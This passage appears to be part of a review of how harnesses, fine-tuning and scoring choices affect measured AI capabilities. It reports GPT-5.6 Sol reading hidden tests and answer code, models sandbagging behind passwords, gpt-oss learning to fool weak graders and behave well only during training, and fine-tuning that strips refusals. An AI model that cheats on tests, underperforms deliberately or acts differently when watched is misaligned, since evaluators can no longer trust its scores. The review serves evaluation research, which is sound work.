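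Better performance can even lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The fitted curve gives a capable model almost no chance of failing very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the slope and move the 50% crossing to a longer task length. A harness that only prevented careless mistakes on easy tasks could therefore make a model more reliable while shortening its measured 50% horizon, though the 80% horizon would show the improvement.

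Multiplying the horizon by a given amount also does not always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For this reason, it could be misleading to compare how much a harness multiplied an old model's horizon with how much it multiplied a new one's.

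The suite may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

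Part of that difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert already familiar with the work might be as much as ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a factor of three or four. But Naam compares the company data with extrapolations for recent models, which METR had not measured directly, so the extrapolation may explain some of the remaining difference.

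Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added harder tasks, which were much longer and more open-ended. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in ReAct. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

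METR normally marks such runs as failures. The table shows how much this choice matters for Sol, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2.7 hours (1.3 to 5.8) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | Not reported | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 3.8 hours | Over 270 hours |

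For the older model, METR had confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs on its longer tasks, and counting those runs as successes multiplied the time horizon by about 1.4. For Sol, the same change multiplied it by at least 24. Sol cheated more, and its results without cheating were already close to the upper limit of the task suite, where a few extra successes on long tasks can push the estimated horizon far beyond the longest task METR has.

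Counting cheating runs as failures can make the horizon too short, because a model that reads a hidden answer may also have been able to solve the task honestly. Yet 11.3 hours isn't a guaranteed minimum, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. The detector METR used on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max caught 95% of known examples, but it could catch fewer from a model that hides its cheating better.

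Counting the runs as successes gives Sol credit for software work that it didn't do. The resulting time horizon of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is also about nine times as long as the longest task in the suite. Discarding the runs left METR with no results on several long tasks that would have helped to fix the upper end of the curve. The remaining tasks constrain it so little that the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

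The right way to treat cheating also depends on what the tester wants to know. An answer that Sol copied from a hidden file is no evidence that it can build reliable software, but finding the file is some evidence that it can break into computer systems, so a single pass-or-fail mark can't measure both abilities.

Trying harder to elicit a model's capabilities might increase cheating, though the evidence is indirect. METR believes that a harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, but it doesn't report an experiment that varied them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI attributes Sol's misbehaviour partly to overeagerness to complete tasks and partly to reading its instructions too permissively. A prompt that discourages giving up early, which METR suggested for Claude Code and Codex, could therefore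 lead such a model to solve more tasks honestly, cheat more, or both. Either would raise the uncorrected score, so a tester would have to read the runs to find out which had happened.

Without a usable time horizon, METR judged whether Sol was dangerous from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

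## Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

The two models METR tested showed no clear gain from Claude Code or Codex, whereas GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning. A developer setting a safety margin for next year's model needs to know which result becomes more likely as models improve.

The gap might shrink because a good harness mostly supplies what a weak model lacks, by making it plan, check its work and recover from errors. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes how developers increasingly train models to do these things on their own. A model that already checks its answers gains little from a harness that prompts it to.

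The gap might instead persist or grow, because a stronger model can make better use of a harness. A weak model may lose track of a ten-step plan that a strong one would carry out. AISI saw something similar with larger token budgets, which raised newer models' hacking scores more than older ones'.

### Five models on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the idea that stronger models need less help, and published the prediction before collecting any data. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that usually require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three harnesses.

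One harness was ReAct, the simple loop that METR also uses. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the model writes a plan, carries it out with tools, and reviews the answer, sending it back if something is wrong. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

Starace measured the gap as the difference between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses. The prediction was that the flagship models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5, would have smaller gaps than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. This was roughly right at Level 1, except for Sonnet. Haiku had a gap of 23 points and Sonnet 7, while the three flagship models had gaps of 13, 6 and 4. The Level 2 gaps, which the table gives in percentage points, are harder to interpret.

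| Model | All three harnesses, crashed runs counted as failures | All three harnesses, crashed runs dropped | The two harnesses with the same tools, crashed runs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Starace concludes that the prediction failed, mainly because of Opus's 27.9-point gap, the largest in the study. Opus answered 56% of Level 2 questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness. But this figure leaves out runs that crashed because the software mishandled errors from Anthropic's web tool. The fault ended 314 runs, about 5% of the planned total, all with Claude models in the two planning harnesses.

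Counting the crashes as failures gives Opus a gap of 14 points, which is too low if any of those runs would have succeeded. Dropping the crashed runs probably makes the gap too high. The crashes happened after the software had removed older material from a run's history, so they mostly affected long runs, which tend to come from hard questions. Dropping those runs therefore leaves the planning harnesses with easier questions, while ReAct's questions stay the same.

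The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. A gap caused by a better search tool is still an elicitation gap, but it doesn't show that strong models benefit more from planning and review.

The result reverses in a comparison of the two planning harnesses, the only ones with identical tools. The gap between them falls from 26.2 points for Haiku to 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, as Starace had predicted. But the planner-then-executor harness hurt Haiku, which scored 25% at Level 2 with it and 31% in plain ReAct, so Haiku's large gap doesn't quite mean that it needed more help. Gemini, a flagship model, still differed by 10.9 points between the same two harnesses, so a strong model can also be sensitive to its harness.

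Starace's method of calculating the gap also inflates small gaps. It subtracts the worst of three scores from the best, so the result can never be negative and chance alone produces a positive gap. Starace treats GPT-5.5's 5.8-point gap as borderline evidence of a real effect. A direct comparison of the model's best and worst harnesses gives a 95% interval from 13 points in favour of one to nearly 2 points in favour of the other, which is compatible with no difference.

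Starace planned to let the models reason before answering but turned reasoning off for all of them because the pilot costs were unpredictable. A separate planning step may do some of what reasoning would have done, so these gaps could be smaller in ordinary use. The study also compares models of different sizes, most of them from the same period, rather than comparing models with their successors.

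The results support Starace's more cautious conclusion that the gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve", but they are weak evidence that it grows.

### Software repair

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in shared harnesses, shows larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small subset of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, a harness built for software repair, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the general-purpose harness, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in the general-purpose harness.

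The spreads are much narrower for Claude Opus 4.5. On SWE-bench Pro it scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, 9.5 points higher. On the full SWE-bench Verified, its score in the minimal harness was only 4 points below the best result of 2025.

These figures of 34, 9.5 and 4 points don't establish that the gap is closing. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 came out within months of each other, and Opus is the larger model. Each figure also comes from a different set of problems and a different pair of harnesses. A general-purpose harness that handles code badly can produce a large gap for any model. Faulty problems limit how far a score near 80% on SWE-bench Verified can rise, while SWE-bench Pro leaves much more room for improvement.

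The Center for AI Safety's figures make a better comparison because they come from successive models by one developer in the same two harnesses. OpenAI's own harness raised GPT-5's score by 25 points and GPT-5.4's by about 4. These figures are the clearest sign of a shrinking gap in software repair, but they cover only two models, and other harness changes have helped GPT-5.4 more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite an automated search for a better harness that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

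They also ran an experiment of their own on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per problem.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Gain, minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |

The improved harness compresses the model's history and retries failed tool calls. The full harness adds checks at every step and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong. The variance in scores between harnesses was nearly eight times the variance between models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model.

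The study's design favours that conclusion. It used three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and a deliberately poor minimal harness, with wordy tool descriptions and no way to recover from errors. A wider range of models and a narrower range of harnesses would have lowered the ratio.

The order of the models changed in six of nine comparisons, but the models were usually only a few points apart, about the gap that chance can produce with 100 problems. Starace cites a larger analysis by Ndzomga, covering 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, in which changing the harness made scores hard to predict but left the ranking of agents stable. Both findings can be true if harnesses mostly reorder models that were nearly tied.

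Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that harnesses will still matter as models improve. A model can use only the information its harness gives it and the history its harness keeps, so it cannot recover from an error that the harness leaves out. They also point out that Anthropic has redesigned the parts of Claude Code as its models improved, instead of removing them.

The argument about missing information holds at any level of capability, and ARC-AGI-3 is a good example. It applies less well to planning and checking, which a model can learn to do for itself. In one case that Zhang, Xu and colleagues list, a simpler harness even worked better. Vercel, a software company, cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, and success on its tasks rose from 80% to 100%. The best harness may therefore become simpler as models improve, and an evaluator who keeps an elaborate one from the year before could limit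 a new model's performance.

### Letting a model rewrite its harness

People now automate the search for better harnesses, which makes strong elicitation available to anyone who can pay for the computing. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model improve its own harness over repeated rounds, without help from human engineers or a stronger model. The initial harness had a short prompt and basic tools for reading, editing and running files.

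1. The model attempts a set of practice tasks, and the system records what it did and why the benchmark's checks rejected each failure.
2. The system groups the failures by their cause. Two runs may both have timed out, one because the model kept repeating a failed command and the other because it waited for a long download, and these belong in different groups.
3. The same model reads a summary of the groups and proposes several small edits to the harness, each aimed at one kind of failure.
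4. The system tests each edit on the practice tasks and on held-out tasks, whose records the model never sees. It keeps an edit only if the number of tasks passed rises on at least one set and falls on neither.
5. The system merges the edits that it kept, and the next round starts from the new harness.

The harness edits are often mundane. MiniMax M2.5 tended to explore for a long time without writing the required file. Its final harness included instructions to create a first version early and, after 50 tool messages, to stop repeating itself and choose the smallest remaining step.

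The table shows the success rates of three openly available models before and after the search. The number in brackets is the factor by which the odds of success rose. AppWorld's tasks span several simulated applications.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% to 36.7% (2.6) | 19.5% to 41.5% (2.9) | 22.5% to 52.2% (3.8) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% to 53.9% (1.6) | 46.0% to 52.5% (1.3) | 48.6% to 58.9% (1.5) |
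| GLM-5 | 46.1% to 57.0% (1.5) | 52.0% to 55.5% (1.2) | 44.4% to 85.0% (7.1) |

On the first two benchmarks, Qwen started far behind and gained the most, as expected if weaker models need more help. But on AppWorld, GLM-5 started level with MiniMax and gained four times as many points. The edits kept there made agents retrieve all the relevant records and finish tasks in the way the benchmark requires. Perhaps GLM-5 could already do most of these tasks but repeatedly missed one or two such details. If so, the size of a gap depends at least as much on whether the harness has a flaw that affects the model as on the model's strength.

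A stronger model may also write better edits. The gains in the table therefore combine a model's skill at designing a harness with its ability to benefit from one.

All nine final harnesses improved both the practice and the held-out scores. This is less impressive given the acceptance rule, which rejects any edit that lowers either score. Because the held-out tasks were used to choose the harness, they can't also serve as an independent test of it. The held-out set was also small. The success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 imply 21 held-out tasks with two attempts each, so chance success on one task could get an edit accepted. The largest gains are too big to be luck, but only testing on new tasks could show how much of the smaller gains would remain.

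### Average success and reach

A lasting gain from a better harness may mean that the model can solve new problems, or that it more often solves problems it already solved occasionally. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Elicitation or Expansion?* by running every task many times.

They use two measures. Pass@1 is the average success rate on a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate of pass@k for that task is

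1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With four attempts and one success, three of the six possible pairs contain no success, so pass@2 is 50%. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over all tasks.

A harness can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of five easy problems half the time and each of five hard ones 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 27.5%, and with 100 attempts at each problem it will probably solve all ten. If a new harness makes the model follow a fixed procedure that always works on the easy problems and never on the hard ones, pass@1 rises to 50%, but the model can solve only the five easy problems, however many attempts it gets.

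Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to search for better harnesses for smaller models. One of their benchmarks was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. In a search that allowed extra model calls and retrievals, the new harness helped Qwen3-8B, a small open model, achieve a higher average success rate on hard questions. But when given 128 attempts at each hard question, the model solved fewer of them than it had with the original harness.

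That outright loss did not recur in the main experiments. With the new harnesses, Qwen3-8B solved between 70.7% and 73.2% of the hard questions within 128 attempts, compared with 70.7% with the original. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, solved 78.0% with the original harness. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, which would mean that the new harnesses added at most one solved question and that the larger model solved at least two more than Qwen3-8B did with any of them. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search with more hard questions in the mix, average success on the hard questions rose by another 2.4 points, but the number solved stayed the same.

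LawBench, where a model predicts the charges in criminal cases, shows the usual pattern more clearly. A new harness raised the pass@1 of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 18.9% to 44.0%, but its pass@64 rose only from 53% to 56%. The model solved 7 of the 100 cases for the first time and no longer solved 4 that it had solved before. Most of the 25-point gain came from the 49 cases that it could solve with either harness.

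Some harnesses did extend what a model could do. On a HotpotQA question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness searched twice with essentially the same question and never found the passage about the producer in 128 attempts. The new harness used the first result to write a better second search, and the model answered correctly 122 times. On the hard AppWorld tasks, new harnesses raised the share that a model solved within 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. Kim and colleagues suggest that interactive tasks leave more room for such gains, because a better harness there can bring the model information it would not otherwise have seen.

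On LawBench, GPT-OSS-120B gained less from new harnesses than the 20B model did. Its pass@1 rose by 10.7 points, from 28.0% to 38.7%, while the smaller model's rose by 25.1 points. The odds of success rose by a factor of 1.6 for the larger model and 3.4 for the smaller one, so a ceiling on scores doesn't explain the difference. On a chemistry benchmark, the new harness lowered the larger model's score at every number of attempts. These results cover only two models and two benchmarks, but they fit the view that stronger models need less help.

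A scoring rule can also create a false gap. With strict matching on HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B because it tended to answer in full sentences and the checker accepted only the bare name. A harness with a prompt for brief answers would have seemed to give the larger model a new ability. Kim and colleagues therefore switched to a more lenient check, under which the larger model scored higher.

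The measure a safety evaluator should use depends on the attacker. Pass@100 suits an attacker who can try 100 times and see at once whether each attempt worked, while pass@1 suits one with a single chance. An evaluator who picks the harness with the best average may choose the wrong one for an attacker who can retry. In one search on HotpotQA, the candidate with the highest pass@1 did not have the highest pass@128.

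### Shortcuts and extra computation

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, ask how much of a gain from harness search comes from exploiting the benchmark, and how much from using more computation. They compare four scores:

- S₀, the score in the original harness
- S₁, the score in the harness that the search found
- S₂, the score in the original harness with as much computation as the new one uses
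- S₃, the score in the new harness after they disable every shortcut that they can find

The total gain, S₁ − S₀, then splits into S₁ − S₃ from shortcuts, S₂ − S₀ from extra computation, and a remainder of S₃ − S₂. Suppose a model goes from 40% (S₀) to 70% (S₁), reaches 45% with extra computation alone (S₂), and falls to 55% without the shortcuts (S₃). Then 15 points came from shortcuts and 5 from computation, which leaves 10. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and a person reviews what it finds. Because the agent can miss some, the remainder is an upper limit on genuine improvement.

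Ding and colleagues ran 25 searches with three search methods, 11 models and four benchmarks. Twenty-one of the searches produced a statistically significant gain. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain in those searches and extra computation for 14%.

All three search methods found a flaw in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used in the searches, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result is provable, and that option was always the right answer. One new harness picks it wherever it appears. On separate test questions, a very small model in this harness correctly answered all 53 that had such an option and 31% of the rest. Testing on held-out questions doesn't expose a shortcut like this when those questions have the same flaw.

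ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, produced a more extreme case. The search turned the harness for the smallest model into a 503-line program with rules for finding and heating tomatoes, and this program scored 100% without calling the model. Claude Opus 4.8 had written the harness, so the score reflects what Opus knows about the game. An evaluator who uses a strong model to improve a weak model's harness can end up measuring the strong model.

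The average of 54% depends on the choice of benchmarks, because LiveMath and ALFWorld supplied 13 of the 21 cases. In the five cases from SWE-bench Verified, shortcuts and extra computation together explained only about a tenth of the gain on average. Two of those five harnesses still did worse than the original on new problems, although Ding and colleagues had found no shortcut in either, so their method evidently misses some overfitting.

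On CREATE, a test of creative association that rewards many varied answers, much of the gain came from a harness that kept the models working longer rather than from a new method. Running the original harness with more computation recovered 49% of the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 75% for Opus 4.8. METR's 2024 guidelines already describe agents that stop too early.

Doing more work doesn't always raise a model's score. In the GAIA study, ReAct made about 22 tool calls per Level 2 question, more than three times as many as the planner-then-executor harness, and it had the lowest score for every model except Haiku. A tester who finds unused budget should therefore check whether using more of it raises the score before attributing a low score to the model stopping early.

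Harness search produced almost no lasting gains for Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study. Opus gained 48.6 points on LiveMath, all from the shortcut. On CREATE, it made a small gain, and only a quarter of that remained after Ding and colleagues accounted for computation. It gained nothing on SWE-bench Verified, where some of the small Qwen models gained around 30 points. This is expected if strong models already do what a better harness would get them to do. But the search method used for Opus differed from the one used for most of the Qwen models, and Opus had to propose its own changes, so its search may have been weaker.

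An overfitted harness is a poor guide to what a model can do in general. But for a criminal with only one kind of target, the harness's shortcut counts as latent capability if the target has the same regularities as the tasks he developed it on.

### Old models in academic papers

Published research can understate what AI can do even when the researchers elicit their model perfectly, because the model may be out of date. *Frontier Lag* audited 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. Starace reports its main result as a median gap of 10.85 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index between the published claims and the frontier at the time of evaluation. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model.

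*Frontier Lag* calls this distance a publication elicitation gap, but it is not the elicitation gap in the sense used so far. Suppose researchers test model m when the best available model is m*. With the earlier notation, the distance between what they measure and what an actor could get from the best model is

L(m*; a, t) − S(m, e₀, b₀) = [L(m*; a, t) − L(m; a, t)] + G.

The term in square brackets is how much lower the score is because the researchers tested an older or weaker model. G is the elicitation gap for the model they tested. Because the index rates models, a difference in index points mostly reflects the bracketed term. The 10.85 points are therefore not an estimate of how much better prompts or harnesses would raise the published scores, nor are they a suitable safety margin for a new model.

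The two problems also need different remedies. Researchers who tested an old model should repeat the work with a current one, and a better harness will not make up for the difference. Those who tested the newest model in a poor harness need a better harness, and readers cannot estimate the error from the model's age. Even if elicitation gaps shrink as models improve, academic papers could fall further behind, because the term in brackets grows whenever new models come out faster than researchers publish.

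## Training a model to reveal what it can do

Someone who has a copy of a model can build a new harness for it, and can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it. Testers who worry about theft or open release therefore have to fine-tune it too. With an ordinary model, they can't tell how much capability their fine-tuning has missed. If it raises a score from 40% to 55%, the highest score the model could reach might be 56% or 90%.

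Researchers get around this by building models with a hidden ability of known size. They train a capable model to answer like a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the researchers then try to reach that score without it. The share of the hidden ability that they recover is

r = (S_after − S_locked) / (S_password − S_locked),

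where S_locked is the score without the password, S_password the score with it, and S_after the score without it once the researchers have fine-tuned the model. If these are 20%, 60% and 50%, r is 75%.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid several abilities in small open models, including writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions. To recover these abilities, they fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations (problems paired with good answers).

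A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance when the answer was a long text. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have uncovered an existing ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

Poor demonstrations limited how much ability the researchers could recover, no matter how many they used. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, which made many mistakes, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they were with the password. Developers can face the same problem. Greenblatt and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 could do more than the earlier model, fine-tuning on those demonstrations may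 not have revealed it.

Training on demonstrations from one locked subject usually recovered the hidden ability in the others too, even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject that was not locked did little to unlock the locked subjects.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the answers that earn a reward more likely. This needs no demonstrations, only a way to check answers. In one version, the researchers had the model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in maths, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

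If a locked model is right 1% of the time, about 6 of its 640 answers in each round are correct. The 64 answers it trains on then contain ten times its usual share of correct answers, and it can improve from there. If it is right only 0.01% of the time, about 94% of rounds contain no correct answer.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues built locked models whose internal processing was also disrupted when the password was missing, which made them harder to unlock. They compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal state while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both the ordinary locked models and the harder ones, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the harder ones. The difference may arise because writing a program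 takes many correct choices in a row, rather than the single one needed to answer a multiple-choice question.

Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it. An outside tester who can only send prompts could see a model fail every programming task and miss an ability that fine-tuning would have uncovered.

### Supervisors weaker than the model

Good demonstrations will be scarce once models can do things that their testers can't. Ryd and colleagues (2026) studied that situation with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. One team trained the model to give plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time when instructed to (The Decoder, *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*). A second team tried to recover its real ability in olympiad maths, science questions and programming. For demonstrations and grading,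 this team had only weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B, plus ten examples with verified answers. The first team knew the second team's methods and could prepare the model against them.

| Training | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations from GPT-4o-mini | 85% to 94% |
| Demonstrations from Llama 3.1-8B | 40% on maths |
| Ten verified demonstrations | 83% to 99% |
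| Reinforcement learning alone, graded by a weaker model | No gain in nearly all maths runs |
| Reinforcement learning alone, on ten verified examples | Failed |
| A weaker model's demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 88% to 99% |

Reinforcement learning alone failed for two reasons. When a weaker model did the grading, gpt-oss learned to write convincing wrong answers that the grader accepted, so its reward rose but its accuracy didn't. The ten verified examples removed that problem, but the model almost never tried a right answer, so there was little to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models had the same difficulty with maths.

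Training on demonstrations first stopped the model from habitually answering wrongly. The model then produced some correct answers, which reinforcement learning could make more common. This worked even with demonstrations from Llama 3.1-8B, although training on those demonstrations alone recovered only 40% of the maths performance.

The method depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When Ryd and colleagues gave it clues to distinguish them, the recovery rate with Llama 3.1-8B as supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on maths and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, the demonstrations reduced the deliberate errors, but reinforcement learning then partly brought them back because the model learned to answer correctly only during training. A tester who checked its answers in training would have thought the method had worked.

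The tasks were short and had one step each. A model can fail at many more points in a long hacking operation, and a supervisor may not be able to tell which step went wrong.

### Revealing an ability and teaching one

In these experiments, the researchers knew that the ability was there. With an ordinary model, a higher score after fine-tuning could also mean that the model has learned something new. Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish the two cases by asking whether a reasonable prompt could have produced the same performance. If a model translates French well when told to imitate a professional translator, it already had the ability, and fine-tuning reveals it. If the model needs a French-English dictionary in the prompt, the prompt has supplied the ability, and fine-tuning teaches it.

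*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to tell sandbagging models from honest ones. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three were honest, though some had odd habits meant to look suspicious. A second team had to find the underperformers. It judged only one of the five models correctly without fine-tuning, and two with it.

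After fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from a test, both underperforming models performed at least as well on that test as they did with the password. The second team still missed one of them because it ran out of time to set up this training for tasks that involve tools, including the hacking test on which that model was underperforming.

But honest models improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so the second team wrongly continued to suspect it. Another, which the team used for comparison, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The team also selected whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which inflates gains somewhat even when the training does nothing.

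The comparison model gained the same 10 points on the reasoning tasks when the team trained it on a programming example instead. A programming example doesn't teach those tasks, so the training probably revealed something the model could already do, such as following the expected format. At noughts and crosses, by contrast, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration because their opponent always played the same way. They could win every game by repeating the moves they had just seen, without getting better at the game in general.

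A single training run can apparently both reveal existing ability and teach new skill. The model that underperformed at hacking without a password scored 13 points higher with it, but training on one demonstration raised its score by about 35 points. Removing the password lock accounts for at most 13 of those points. The other 22 or so could be new skill, or existing ability that the password didn't bring out.

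This model was also an exception to Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that training transfers easily between subjects. It underperformed only at hacking, and training it on other tasks did not improve its hacking score. Training it not to refuse requests didn't help either, although Hofstätter and colleagues had recovered hidden abilities that way. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments succeeded because their training data was closer to the test. Testers may therefore need demonstrations of the dangerous task itself, which are the hardest to get.

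Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights has little need to know whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or taught it, since both kinds of gain count towards latent capability if an attacker can afford the training. The distinction matters more when users can reach a model only through an interface that doesn't allow fine-tuning. A score the developer obtained by teaching the model would then overstate what those users could get from it.

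### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers wanted to know how far an attacker could raise the model's abilities, since OpenAI could not withdraw the weights later. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was too far from the threshold for fine-tuning to matter.

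The imagined attacker has technical skill, good training software and data on the dangerous subject. He can spend millions of dollars on computing but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The training had two parts:

1. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on general tests held up.
2. Further reinforcement learning improved the model in each subject. For biology, it learned to search the web while answering questions, and it practised on expert material and on laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors. For cybersecurity, it worked on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a web browser. The researchers blocked sites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

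They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its High threshold in both subjects. For biology, they also compared it with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table combines their results with the human scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with human experts |
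|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | Lower | Above the expert baseline |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | One point higher | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' joint answer (80%) |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Below a strong individual expert (36.4%) |

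Before the training, the model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to web browsing and the removal of refusals. Neither implies that the model learned much new biology, so much of this gain probably came from abilities it already had.

On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

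Cybersecurity scores barely changed. The small gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing was useful in only 4%.

Wallace and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the model on successful runs by a precursor of o3 and having it choose among several possible actions at each step. Neither method added more than 4 points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would be feasible for an attacker searching published code for flaws, but not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

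### How the results supported the release

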